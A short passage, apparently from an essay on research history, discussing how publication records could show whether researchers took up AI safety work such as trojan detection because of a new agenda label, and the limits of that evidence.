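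Publication records could help show whether anyone took up safety research because of the new label. A researcher who cited the agenda in 2022 but had published on noisy data since 2017 was probably continuing the same work under a new name. A switch from making classifiers more accurate to detecting trojans would be better evidence of influence, particularly if it came before ChatGPT. Even then, someone would have to ask the researcher why they switched, because a grant, a supervisor or a friend's advice could also have been the reason.
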